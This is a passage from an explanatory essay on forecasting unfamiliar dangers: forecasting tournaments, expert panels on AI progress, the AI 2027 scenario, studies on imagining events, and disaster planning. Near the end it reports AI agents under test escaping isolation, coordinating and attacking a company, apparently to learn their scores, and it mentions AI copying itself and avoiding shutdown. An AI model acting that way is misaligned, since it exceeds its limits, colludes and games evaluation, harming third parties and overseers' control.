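to 1. But they were not independent, since the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise of average size, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. The truth is somewhere between, and probably nearer the lower figure. The experts did better on AI progress, then, by a margin that should move people but not settle an argument.

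The tournament teams' written explanations offer a clue to what went wrong. Some people argued that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record, and others that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Both groups were appealing to experience, but they differed over how much of the past to count. By 2025, recent years had turned out to be the better guide to progress on AI benchmarks.

### Where expecting more change was a mistake

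The forecasters erred the other way on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, about one-thirtieth of the lower forecast.

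In both fields, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. If people simply treated the unfamiliar as improbable, they should also have underestimated the chances of cheap clean hydrogen, since hardly anybody in 2022 had lived with it. An unfamiliar future can still sound likely when governments have announced targets for it and companies are raising money to build it.

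Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

The individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, but it made up for this on other questions. Anyone choosing a rule for predicting the future of AI would need to know in advance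 which kind of question they faced, and they can't learn that from an average over 38 mixed questions.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The median draws on many separate judgements without requiring anybody to agree. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not that it beat the trend.

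### Asking the same people again

A tournament records people's beliefs at one time, and this one ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that the institute set up to track how beliefs change among experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and the general public.

In the summer of 2025 the panel judged how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale of technologies that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Nine months later the panel answered again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times:

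| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the public hardly moved. In 2025 the superforecasters were slightly closer to the public than to the experts, but by the spring of 2026 they were 0.17 levels from the experts and 0.64 from the public. They had taken the evidence of those months as a reason to expect more, as people with a good forecasting record should after underestimating AI progress. It is harder to say why the public's views hardly changed. They may not have followed the news about AI, or may have followed it and thought that it changed little.

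The averages also don't show how little most individuals changed their answers. About three-quarters of the 264 experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

Superforecasters were cautious in 2022, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of such agreement before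 2100. If agreement comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

### Forecasts that reality caught up with

Respondents to the same survey also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete, again with 80% success, by the end of 2026. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range of these year-end forecasts.

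The forecasts were not careless. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was that the length of task doubled about every seven months. There were 8.4 months between the opening of the survey and the end of the year, so that rate would give

1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

This is almost exactly what the experts said, though they may not have worked it out this way. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace of recent models, they would have said 6.4 hours. Extending a trend is a good habit, but forecasters still have to choose which past period to measure it from.

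An earlier round had a similar result. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hardest programming problems in a test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

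A reader cautioned that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the 14% forecast corresponded to about two. Four earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. The expert forecast was too low, but the apparent four years of progress in a few weeks amounted to three programming problems.

### A dispute over one question

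Poor wording can make a panel's expectations look higher or lower than they are. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could make a song as good as a major record label's. Household robots could slowly make coffee and load a dishwasher in a tidy kitchen.

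In November 2025, a critic objected that the "slow" scenario described a great deal of progress and that people who expected less had no option to choose. A member of the research team replied that respondents were choosing the description that best matched their view, so anyone who expected less could pick "slow". He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. His reply answers the complaint about the missing option, but not the worry that respondents will infer from the label what a sensible person would consider a low forecast.

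The critic's other objection was stronger. The organisers had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and had reported the average answer for "rapid" as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expected share of the panel is not the same as a probability of rapid progress. A panellist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 25%. Another who sees a 25% chance that everyone will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will may also answer 25%. Only the second thinks the whole panel might agree that progress was rapid. The institute accepted the point and now reports the answers as expected shares of the panel.

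### Insiders and their own predictions

AI researchers have sometimes been too optimistic about their own field. In a 1957 speech, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Finally, they expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the speech.

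Simon and Newell knew more about AI than almost anyone alive. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had recently built a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. By 1957, they therefore had direct evidence that machines could reason. But the problems their program had solved were not typical of those ahead, and their inside knowledge of this early success made them too confident about how quickly the rest would follow.

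A group of insiders, including a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario of rapid progress mentioned earlier, in April 2025. In mid-2026 they judged that AI had progressed at about 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario described. At 75%, the fifteen months since publication would have brought about eleven months of the scenario's progress, putting actual progress about four months behind.

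The writers thought that the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to what happened. The next section was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them large amounts of computing power, which the writers don't think has happened. The leading American company has also protected itself against top criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, and they doubt that any real company has. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, at least on the survey measure they had chosen. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

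This is a good record for such a specific story, and most forecasters don't publish their errors. But the writers graded their own predictions. They chose the measures and how to combine them, and some of the most important figures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, are partly their own estimates. The latest grading also leaves out some of the oldest predictions. An outsider could reasonably arrive at a lower number.

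The grade is also limited evidence about the sceptics' accuracy, which depends on how slow they expected progress to be. If the true speed was 75% of the scenario's, someone who in April 2025 expected 50% would have been about as far off as the scenario, in the other direction. Someone who expected hardly any progress would have been much further off than either.

AI progressed faster in the scenario than some of its writers expected. Their forecasting model at the time gave a date of December 2028 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. One of them put his own median at 2030 because he thought the model probably left out unforeseen obstacles. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Simon and Newell's forecasts would also have benefited from an allowance for unforeseen obstacles.

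### What a maths test says about extinction

None of these results shows directly who is right about catastrophe. Before an AI that scores well on a maths test could cause human extinction, it would have to become far more capable, do something that could kill nearly everyone, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. Benchmarks provide evidence about how AI capabilities are growing, but very little about whether advanced AI would have dangerous aims or how well governments and companies would respond.

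A survey after the tournament shows how much of the disagreement lies in those later steps. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree, arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts still thought extinction six times as likely. The starting figures differ from those in the table because they cover only the people who answered the later survey.

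If the Olympiad result convinced a superforecaster that AGI was coming by 2070, her own group's figures would justify raising her estimate from about 0.2% to about 1%. To justify adopting the experts' 6%, she would also need evidence about what AGI would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's forecasting accuracy on 38 resolved questions about the near future and how worried they were about long-run risk. Only some of those questions were about AI, and 38 is a small number for measuring anyone's skill, so the institute could have missed a modest link.

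In the follow-up with the 22 people, the organisers looked for a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by about one. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%.

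Waiting for the catastrophe itself is no help either. Suppose that 2100 arrives and AI has not wiped out humanity. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%, so the result would favour the superforecasters by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

to 1, which is almost no evidence. If AI does wipe out humanity, nobody will be left to add up the scores.

Some intermediate questions may be better tests. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, this would favour the experts by 9 to 1, though again mainly on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the panel's ninth survey, which also covers smaller events in which AI causes harm, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of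 an AI model. These are still far from extinction, but unlike maths tests, they involve AI doing damage and people trying to prevent it.

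## What changes people's sense of what could happen

Four months of argument barely changed the views of participants in the extinction tournament, and none of the texts in Field's reading experiment measurably changed the AI experts' views. Yet psychologists have changed people's expectations within minutes, sometimes just by asking them to picture an event. Someone who then thinks the event more likely may have noticed a possibility she had overlooked, or she may only have a clearer mental image of it. Researchers can tell which by checking whether her judgement became more accurate, but few have done this.

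### Picturing an event

Carroll (1978) describes two early experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. In one, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the American presidential election of 1976, before it took place. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the other students did. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the exercise was hypothetical.

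In the other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to one of the major bowl games, which leading teams play after the regular season. But imagining a good season did not affect predictions of the team's win-loss record.

Some students in each experiment also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but they answered much like those who had only imagined it. Carroll took this to suggest that an event seems more likely when it becomes easier to imagine, even if people have not worked out what would cause it.

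Carter won the election, so the students who had imagined his victory probably made better forecasts, but only because the experimenter had chosen that outcome for them to imagine. If he had asked them to imagine a Ford victory, they would probably have moved towards the wrong answer.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that imagining can also change what people do. People who had imagined the benefits of cable television were more likely to ask for a free trial, and eventually to subscribe, than people who had received an information packet about it. In a later study by Gregory, Burroughs and Ainslie, people imagined either being in a car accident or something irrelevant. When someone supposedly from a consumer group phoned them afterwards, those who had imagined the accident agreed more with statements on traffic safety.

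Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed that people become more confident in an event after imagining or explaining it because they temporarily assume that it is true. They consider how well it would account for what they know, and the assumption changes how they frame the question, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for. As a result, they give too little attention to other outcomes. Tešić and Hahn note that people also become more confident when someone else provides the explanation, so a well-explained scenario could have the same effect on its readers.

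If Koehler is right, considering another outcome as well should protect people from the bias. Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this in three experiments in *Multiple Explanation*. Explaining two outcomes instead of one reduced the bias, even when the second was not the opposite of the first, but only if people found the second outcome plausible enough. This limits the method where planners need it most, because someone who thinks a three-week blackout is absurd will probably gain little from explaining how one could happen.

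Asking people for too many examples of something can make them less convinced of it. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in which people recalled either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, because they found it hard to think of that many. For the same reason, a workshop leader who asks a sceptical team for twelve ways the grid could fail might leave them less worried than one who asks for three.

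Ease of imagining also affects how people treat a small probability they are given. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. In an invented example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a coincidental match sounds negligible, but in a city of a million people, about ten others would match. The second description adds only the city's population, but it may help a juror understand the first.

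### Splitting an event into cases

People also raise their estimates when someone lists the ways an event could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support s(A), which reflects how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

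s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is a general description that covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, then naming the cases usually increases the support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives "a three-week blackout" a support of 1 and "no such blackout" a support of 9, which makes the judged probability of the blackout 10%. A colleague then describes how an ice storm, sabotage or failed transformers could cause one, and its support rises to 2. The judged probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the grid hasn't changed. If the colleague also lists ways a fault could end within hours or days, and support for "no such blackout" rises from 9 to 16, the judged probability falls to 2/18, or about 11%.

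Unlike adding details to a story, listing an event's alternative causes should not change its probability, because the list covers the same event as the general description.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. The physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the chance of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

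To check whether the physicians had simply overrated whatever outcome they were asked about, the researchers gave the same case to medical students in Toronto, but with only two possible outcomes. One group put the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay at 78%, and the other put the chance that he would die there at 21%. These add up to 99%, as the theory predicts. People seem to go wrong when they compare one specific outcome with a vague collection of alternatives.

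Another possibility is that people take the question itself as a hint that an outcome is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. People could not take that digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%.

In the heart-attack case, mentioning an outcome made judgements worse, because all four groups gave figures above those in the medical literature. In another case, mentioning outcomes reminded doctors of possibilities they had neglected. Doctors at Stanford estimated how likely different causes of a young woman's stomach pain were. Those who saw a short list of two diagnoses gave 50% to "none of the above". Others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave a total of 69% to those three and "none of the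 above", which together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The doctors with the short list had apparently given too little weight to illnesses that were not on it.

Something similar may happen when people judge the future. A woman who grew up with power cuts can list their causes without help, while a man who has never had one lumps them all under "something else". Describing the causes to him would partly make up for his lack of experience, but it would make his estimate more accurate only if that estimate had been too low, and support theory cannot show whether it was.

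Naming more possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students given only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those also given four other, more serious conditions. The researchers advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail.

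Karmarkar (2022) notes that listing causes generally makes an outcome seem more likely. But it also cites a contrary case, in which Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing untypical examples of an event made people judge it less likely. This matters for strange futures, because someone who tries to convey a danger by listing its oddest causes may make people take it less seriously.

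### Scenario exercises and forecasting courses

These experiments suggest that considering many scenarios could make every one of them seem too likely. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a similar effect among political experts. He had sorted them into "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas, held them more tentatively and generally forecast better. In his scenario exercises, the experts considered several possible futures before giving probabilities. Some gave probabilities that added up to more than 1, although only one of the futures could happen.

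*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about the book, describes how experts responded to a scenario exercise meant to open their minds. Hedgehogs, the closed-minded experts, dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories as far-fetched, and their accuracy did not change. Foxes, the open-minded experts, took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities.

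An invented example shows how this can happen. A forecaster gives 60% to no change in a country's politics, 20% to a change for the better and 20% to a change for the worse. After reading vivid scenarios about both kinds of change, she raises each of them to 40%, which makes a total of 140%. One way to score her is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between her probabilities and what happened, so that lower is better:

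| What happens | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Either kind of change | 1.04 | 0.88 |

The scenarios improve her score if politics changes and worsen it if nothing changes. They help her overall only if change comes more than 60% of the time, and politics in most countries changes less often than that. Dividing her figures by 1.4 makes them add up to 100% again, but her score when nothing changes would still be about 0.49. She therefore loses accuracy mainly because she expects too much change, which also pushed her total above 100%.

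A later experiment had a better result. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to one of two courses, each about 45 minutes long, or to no course. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures and consider more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. The probability course taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

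In the first year, people who took the scenario course were more accurate than people who took no course, and people who took the probability course did better still, though the gains were modest. In the first week of a question, the average Brier score of people working alone was 0.44 without a course, 0.41 after the scenario course and 0.40 after the probability course. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that both kinds of training improved accuracy by around 10% in four years of research.

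The warnings may explain why the scenario course helped and Tetlock's exercises did not. Nobody has shown this directly, because the course taught other things alongside the warnings and its participants were different from Tetlock's.

Working with others improved forecasts more clearly than either course. Mellers and colleagues found that team members were more accurate than people who worked alone but could see everyone else's forecasts. This second group was more accurate than people who saw no one else's forecasts. Team members could share news articles and criticise each other's reasoning, but they had also received extra instruction in working together.

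We can't assume that these results apply to unfamiliar risks. The questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, stayed open for about 100 days on average. Forecasters therefore soon found out when they had been too impressed by a scenario, but someone who reads about a catastrophe predicted for 2060 gets no such feedback.

### Teaching children that strange things can happen

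Young children are a harder test of whether experience can change what people think is possible, because they often deny that improbable events could happen. Shtulman and Carey gave four-year-olds practice in telling improbable events from impossible ones in one limited setting. The children still said improbable events could not happen in real life, so anything they learned did not carry over from that setting.

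Bowman-Smith, Shtulman and Friedman review other attempts that failed in *Distant Lands Make for Distant Possibilities*. Five-year-olds who pictured an improbable event happening still called it impossible. So did six-year-olds who heard an explanation of how it could happen, or who thought of one themselves. Carroll's students, by contrast, already knew that either candidate could win. Imagining an event may make it seem likelier mainly to people who already accept that it could happen.

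Showing preschoolers an improbable event alongside an impossible one helped them pick the one that was possible. Children were also more willing to accept improbable events as possible when their parents had speculated with them about how the events could happen, but this is only an association, and parents who speculate may differ in other ways.

Bowman-Smith and colleagues asked 120 Canadian children aged 5 to 7 whether events such as keeping a zebra in a bedroom could happen, either in Canada or in a country very far away. The children accepted about 26% of the improbable events as possible when the setting was Canada. When it was the distant country, the younger children accepted 38% and the older ones 49%.

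The children became better at recognising what is possible, but they also accepted slightly more impossible events, such as having a pet unicorn. Acceptance of these events rose from 2% or less to between 8% and 10%. In a follow-up experiment, the younger children accepted ordinary events 99% of the time for Canada but only 88% for a distant country. They seem to have become less sure about everything in the distant country. Hume recommended much the same doubt to people who have never seen Muscovy in winter.

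Bowman-Smith and colleagues cite evidence that adults think rare diseases are more likely to strike people far away than people nearby. A person can therefore accept that a strange danger is real and still think it happens elsewhere.

### Stories set in the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported an attempt to make such dangers feel closer. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. An AI system then wrote the opening of a story in which an event disrupted their life, and they continued it for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore. The AI mostly supplied physical detail, and the participants supplied thoughts and feelings.

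The researchers ran two randomised experiments. One, with 1,007 American adults, was about cuts to science funding, and the story began with a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants in each experiment read a story by experts instead. Others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

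| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 65% of those who read the experts' story. For an effect of 0.90, the figure is about 82%.

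Closeness here means that people could picture how the issue would affect them and felt it was relevant to their lives. The outcome questions did not cover how likely a satellite attack was, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. They also asked their questions straight after the writing, so the effect might fade within days.

Some participants learned how much of an ordinary day depends on satellites, including card payments and navigation. This gave them good reason to think that an attack on satellites would do more damage than they had thought, but little evidence about whether one will happen. A person could therefore reasonably support more spending on satellite security without changing her estimate of how likely an attack is.

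In the science-funding experiment, the effects were larger for people who knew little about the subject. Compared with the experts' story, a personal story raised closeness by 0.55 among them and by 0.16 among the rest. The error view would predict this, because people who lack experience of a danger gain the most from a substitute for it. But people who knew the subject well may already have made up their minds. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts' story was about a girl whose cancer doctors had cured, not about a patient waiting for a doctor.

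Specific details helped some people and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave for the science story's success, and also their second most common complaint. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". About 37% of the substantive complaints in the satellite experiment were about implausibility, but policy views changed more there than in the science experiment.

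Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the same system could make an invented risk feel close. Their safeguards depend on an honest operator, because the operator chooses the event and how strongly the AI steers the story. The system cannot by itself improve anyone's judgement of which dangers are real, because it works equally well for imaginary ones.

### Whether detailed AI scenarios inform or mislead

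Scenario writers have long hoped that scenarios could replace missing experience. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), the futurist Herman Kahn said that scenarios give people "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, such as those that nuclear weapons created. *AI 2027* is a prominent attempt to do this for advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, defends the approach in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*.

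Kokotajlo argues that people who write a scenario year by year learn things they would miss by thinking abstractly. While preparing *AI 2027*, his team played war games in which people took the parts of governments and companies. In one game, players used advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector. It made treaties easier to enforce, because each side could question the other's leaders, but it also let a president test his officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team had not been thinking about lie detectors before that game.

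He also thinks scenarios make disagreements easier to examine. Two people who have each written a scenario with dates can find where their stories diverge, and later see whose was closer to what happened. This would help with a problem in the tournament's follow-up, where the two sides understood each other but had few near-term questions whose answers could settle their disagreement.

Other defenders value scenarios mainly for communication. They report that people new to the subject keep asking for a complete story of how AI could take over, and lose interest when the discussion is about probabilities. They see a scenario as one example from a wide range of futures, detailed to make it easy to follow. Their evidence is mostly their own conversations. Field's experiment can't settle whether newcomers respond this way, because his readers were AI experts.

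Critics reply that such stories create an illusion of certainty. As Sun puts the objection, each step may sound reasonable, but the probability of the whole story becomes very low once you multiply the steps together. If a scenario has twelve steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is

0.8¹² ≈ 7%

Kokotajlo accepts this. He says the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small" and that his team presents it as one branch among many. He still expects broad similarities between the story and what happens.

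A story's ending can be more likely than the whole story, because other paths could lead to it. A city can lose power for three weeks without an ice storm or a dockers' strike. Refuting one step in *AI 2027* therefore doesn't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, and neither does finding every step convincing. Koehler's review suggests that seeing one path in detail will raise a reader's confidence whether or not the path justifies it.

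More scenarios might help, as Kokotajlo hopes. *AI 2027* has two endings, and at the time of the interview his team was working on two more branches. The team also held a contest for outside scenarios, but it received only about 15 entries, most of them poor in his opinion. He judged them partly by plausibility, and marked down one in which a speech by the Pope led to global governance. That may have been a sound decision, but it also shows the difficulty Urueña described, because people who collect scenarios to widen their view use their existing view to judge them.

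People who expect AI to go well may also be at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo complains that they rarely say in detail how companies would make AI safe or who would control it. Support theory predicts that readers will overrate catastrophe if it is described in more detail than success. Optimists could correct this by writing detailed stories too, but readers may then overrate every outcome at once, as Tetlock's foxes did.

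An experiment could settle the factual part of the dispute. Researchers could give people one scenario, several with different endings, or a plain list of arguments, then ask them to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to a complete set of outcomes. Asking again after a month would show whether any change lasted. Nobody seems to have done this with *AI 2027*, so both its defenders and its critics are guessing about how it affects readers.

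### Whether events persuade where arguments did not

Real events have an advantage over stories because nobody can dismiss them as fiction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test would score them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other incidents involving their models by the end of September.

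These incidents seem well suited to testing whether experience changes people's minds, but no one appears to have cleanly compared opinion before and after them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to the right design because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It surveyed them in April and May, and a later round with the same questions would show how much each person's views had changed.

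A change in the panel's forecasts after the attack would not show why they had changed. The superforecasters on the panel already expected more from AI in the spring than they had the summer before, so a further rise might have come without the attack. New models and public warnings from company leaders also came out in the same months. Researchers couldn't simply compare people who heard about the attack with people who did not, because those who follow AI news differ from those who don't. The best evidence would come from a survey that happened to be under way when the news broke, provided the people who answered just before and just after were otherwise alike.

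Even a perfect survey could be misread. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance, and another a 50% chance, that advanced agents will regularly break out of the limits people set for them. Both agree that an attack like the one in July was four times as likely if this is true. By Bayes' rule, the first person should move to about 17% and the second to 80%. Both have reasoned correctly and become more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to about 63, and a pollster might report that the attack had divided them.

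The same near-miss can reassure one person and alarm another, as when a house survives a hurricane, and people may likewise disagree about what the attack was evidence of. Someone who thinks of AI as a controllable tool can point out that the agents were taking a hacking test and that OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, while someone who expects AI to escape control can point out that hundreds of isolated agents found a way to work together.

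The sceptics in the tournament's follow-up offer a more precise test because, unlike respondents to most polls, they wrote down in advance what would change their minds. The July attack did not amount to the finding they had said would raise their estimate of the danger, but it concerned some of the same fears about agents acting beyond people's control. Asking the same 22 people again would take little effort.

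## Planning for dangers nobody has lived through

A city council can decide whether to prepare for a three-week blackout without settling how likely one is. It only needs to know whether the chance is high enough to make the preparations worth their cost. This is often easier to judge, which helps when nobody on the council has lived through such a blackout and members' sense of what is plausible is unreliable.

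### How small a chance is worth preparing for

Suppose that preparing costs C, that the danger would cause a loss L, and that the preparations would prevent a share r of this loss. If the danger has a probability p, preparing saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth the money when

p > C / (rL)

For example, the council could spend £1 million on generators for hospitals and water pumps. A long blackout would cost the city £500 million, and the generators would prevent 40% of that loss (all these figures are invented). The threshold is then 1 / (0.4 × 500), or 0.5%.

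An adviser tells a council that a blackout is "implausible". If she means a 0.1% chance, each pound spent on generators saves 20p on average, but if she means 2%, it saves £4. Unless she can say which is closer, the council can't use her judgement to decide whether to buy the generators.

The formula treats a loss of £500 million as 500 times as bad as one of £1 million, but a city that the larger loss would bankrupt should prepare at a lower probability than the formula suggests. The share r may also be as hard to estimate as p, since nobody has tried the generators in a blackout of that length.

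If the council thinks that 0.1% and 2% are equally likely to be the right figure, it should use the average, 1.05%, and buy the generators, though it might pay for a study first. Buying at once would gain the council an average of £1.1 million after the cost of the generators. If a study could show which figure was right, the council would buy only at 2%, and its average gain would rise to £1.5 million before paying for the study. The study is therefore worth up to £400,000.

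Uuk and colleagues recommend something similar for loss of control over AI. They say that weak plausibility is no reason for inaction and call for sustained investment in testing AI systems, but they also warn regulators not to take resources from risks with stronger evidence. They add that researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. If so, a regulator who demands the same standard of proof for every risk would neglect some dangers because they are too dangerous to test properly.

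### Imagining disasters as a routine

Planners cannot estimate the probability of a danger until someone has thought of it. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), on the attacks of 11 September 2001, concluded that the American government had suffered a failure of imagination. The report acknowledged that "imagination is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies" and recommended making it a routine part of their work.

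It described a procedure that analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that would point to the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ways to get an earlier warning.

Several officials had considered before 2001 that aircraft could be used as weapons, but the Commission found that the government had not worked through the idea in this way. The procedure would break Schelling's circle because analysts would have to examine a contingency before dismissing it. But it works only if a team can imagine things outside its members' shared experience.

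Role-play may help people plan for dangers nobody has lived through. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes wargames that give participants opposing roles to see what strategies emerge. Avin also notes that when governments gather expert opinion, they tend to avoid areas of high uncertainty or disagreement, which may be the areas that most need attention.

In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke recommends supplementing the usual probabilistic thinking with *possibilistic* thinking, which starts from the worst that could happen and what would follow from it.

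Possibilistic thinking works best when many possible causes have the same consequence. Hospitals need generators whether an ice storm, sabotage or a solar storm cuts off the power, so a council can plan for the loss of power without deciding which cause is plausible. But the council can't use this approach to decide how much to spend. The list of possible disasters is endless, so at some point the council has to judge which ones deserve its money.

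### Plans that work in more than one future

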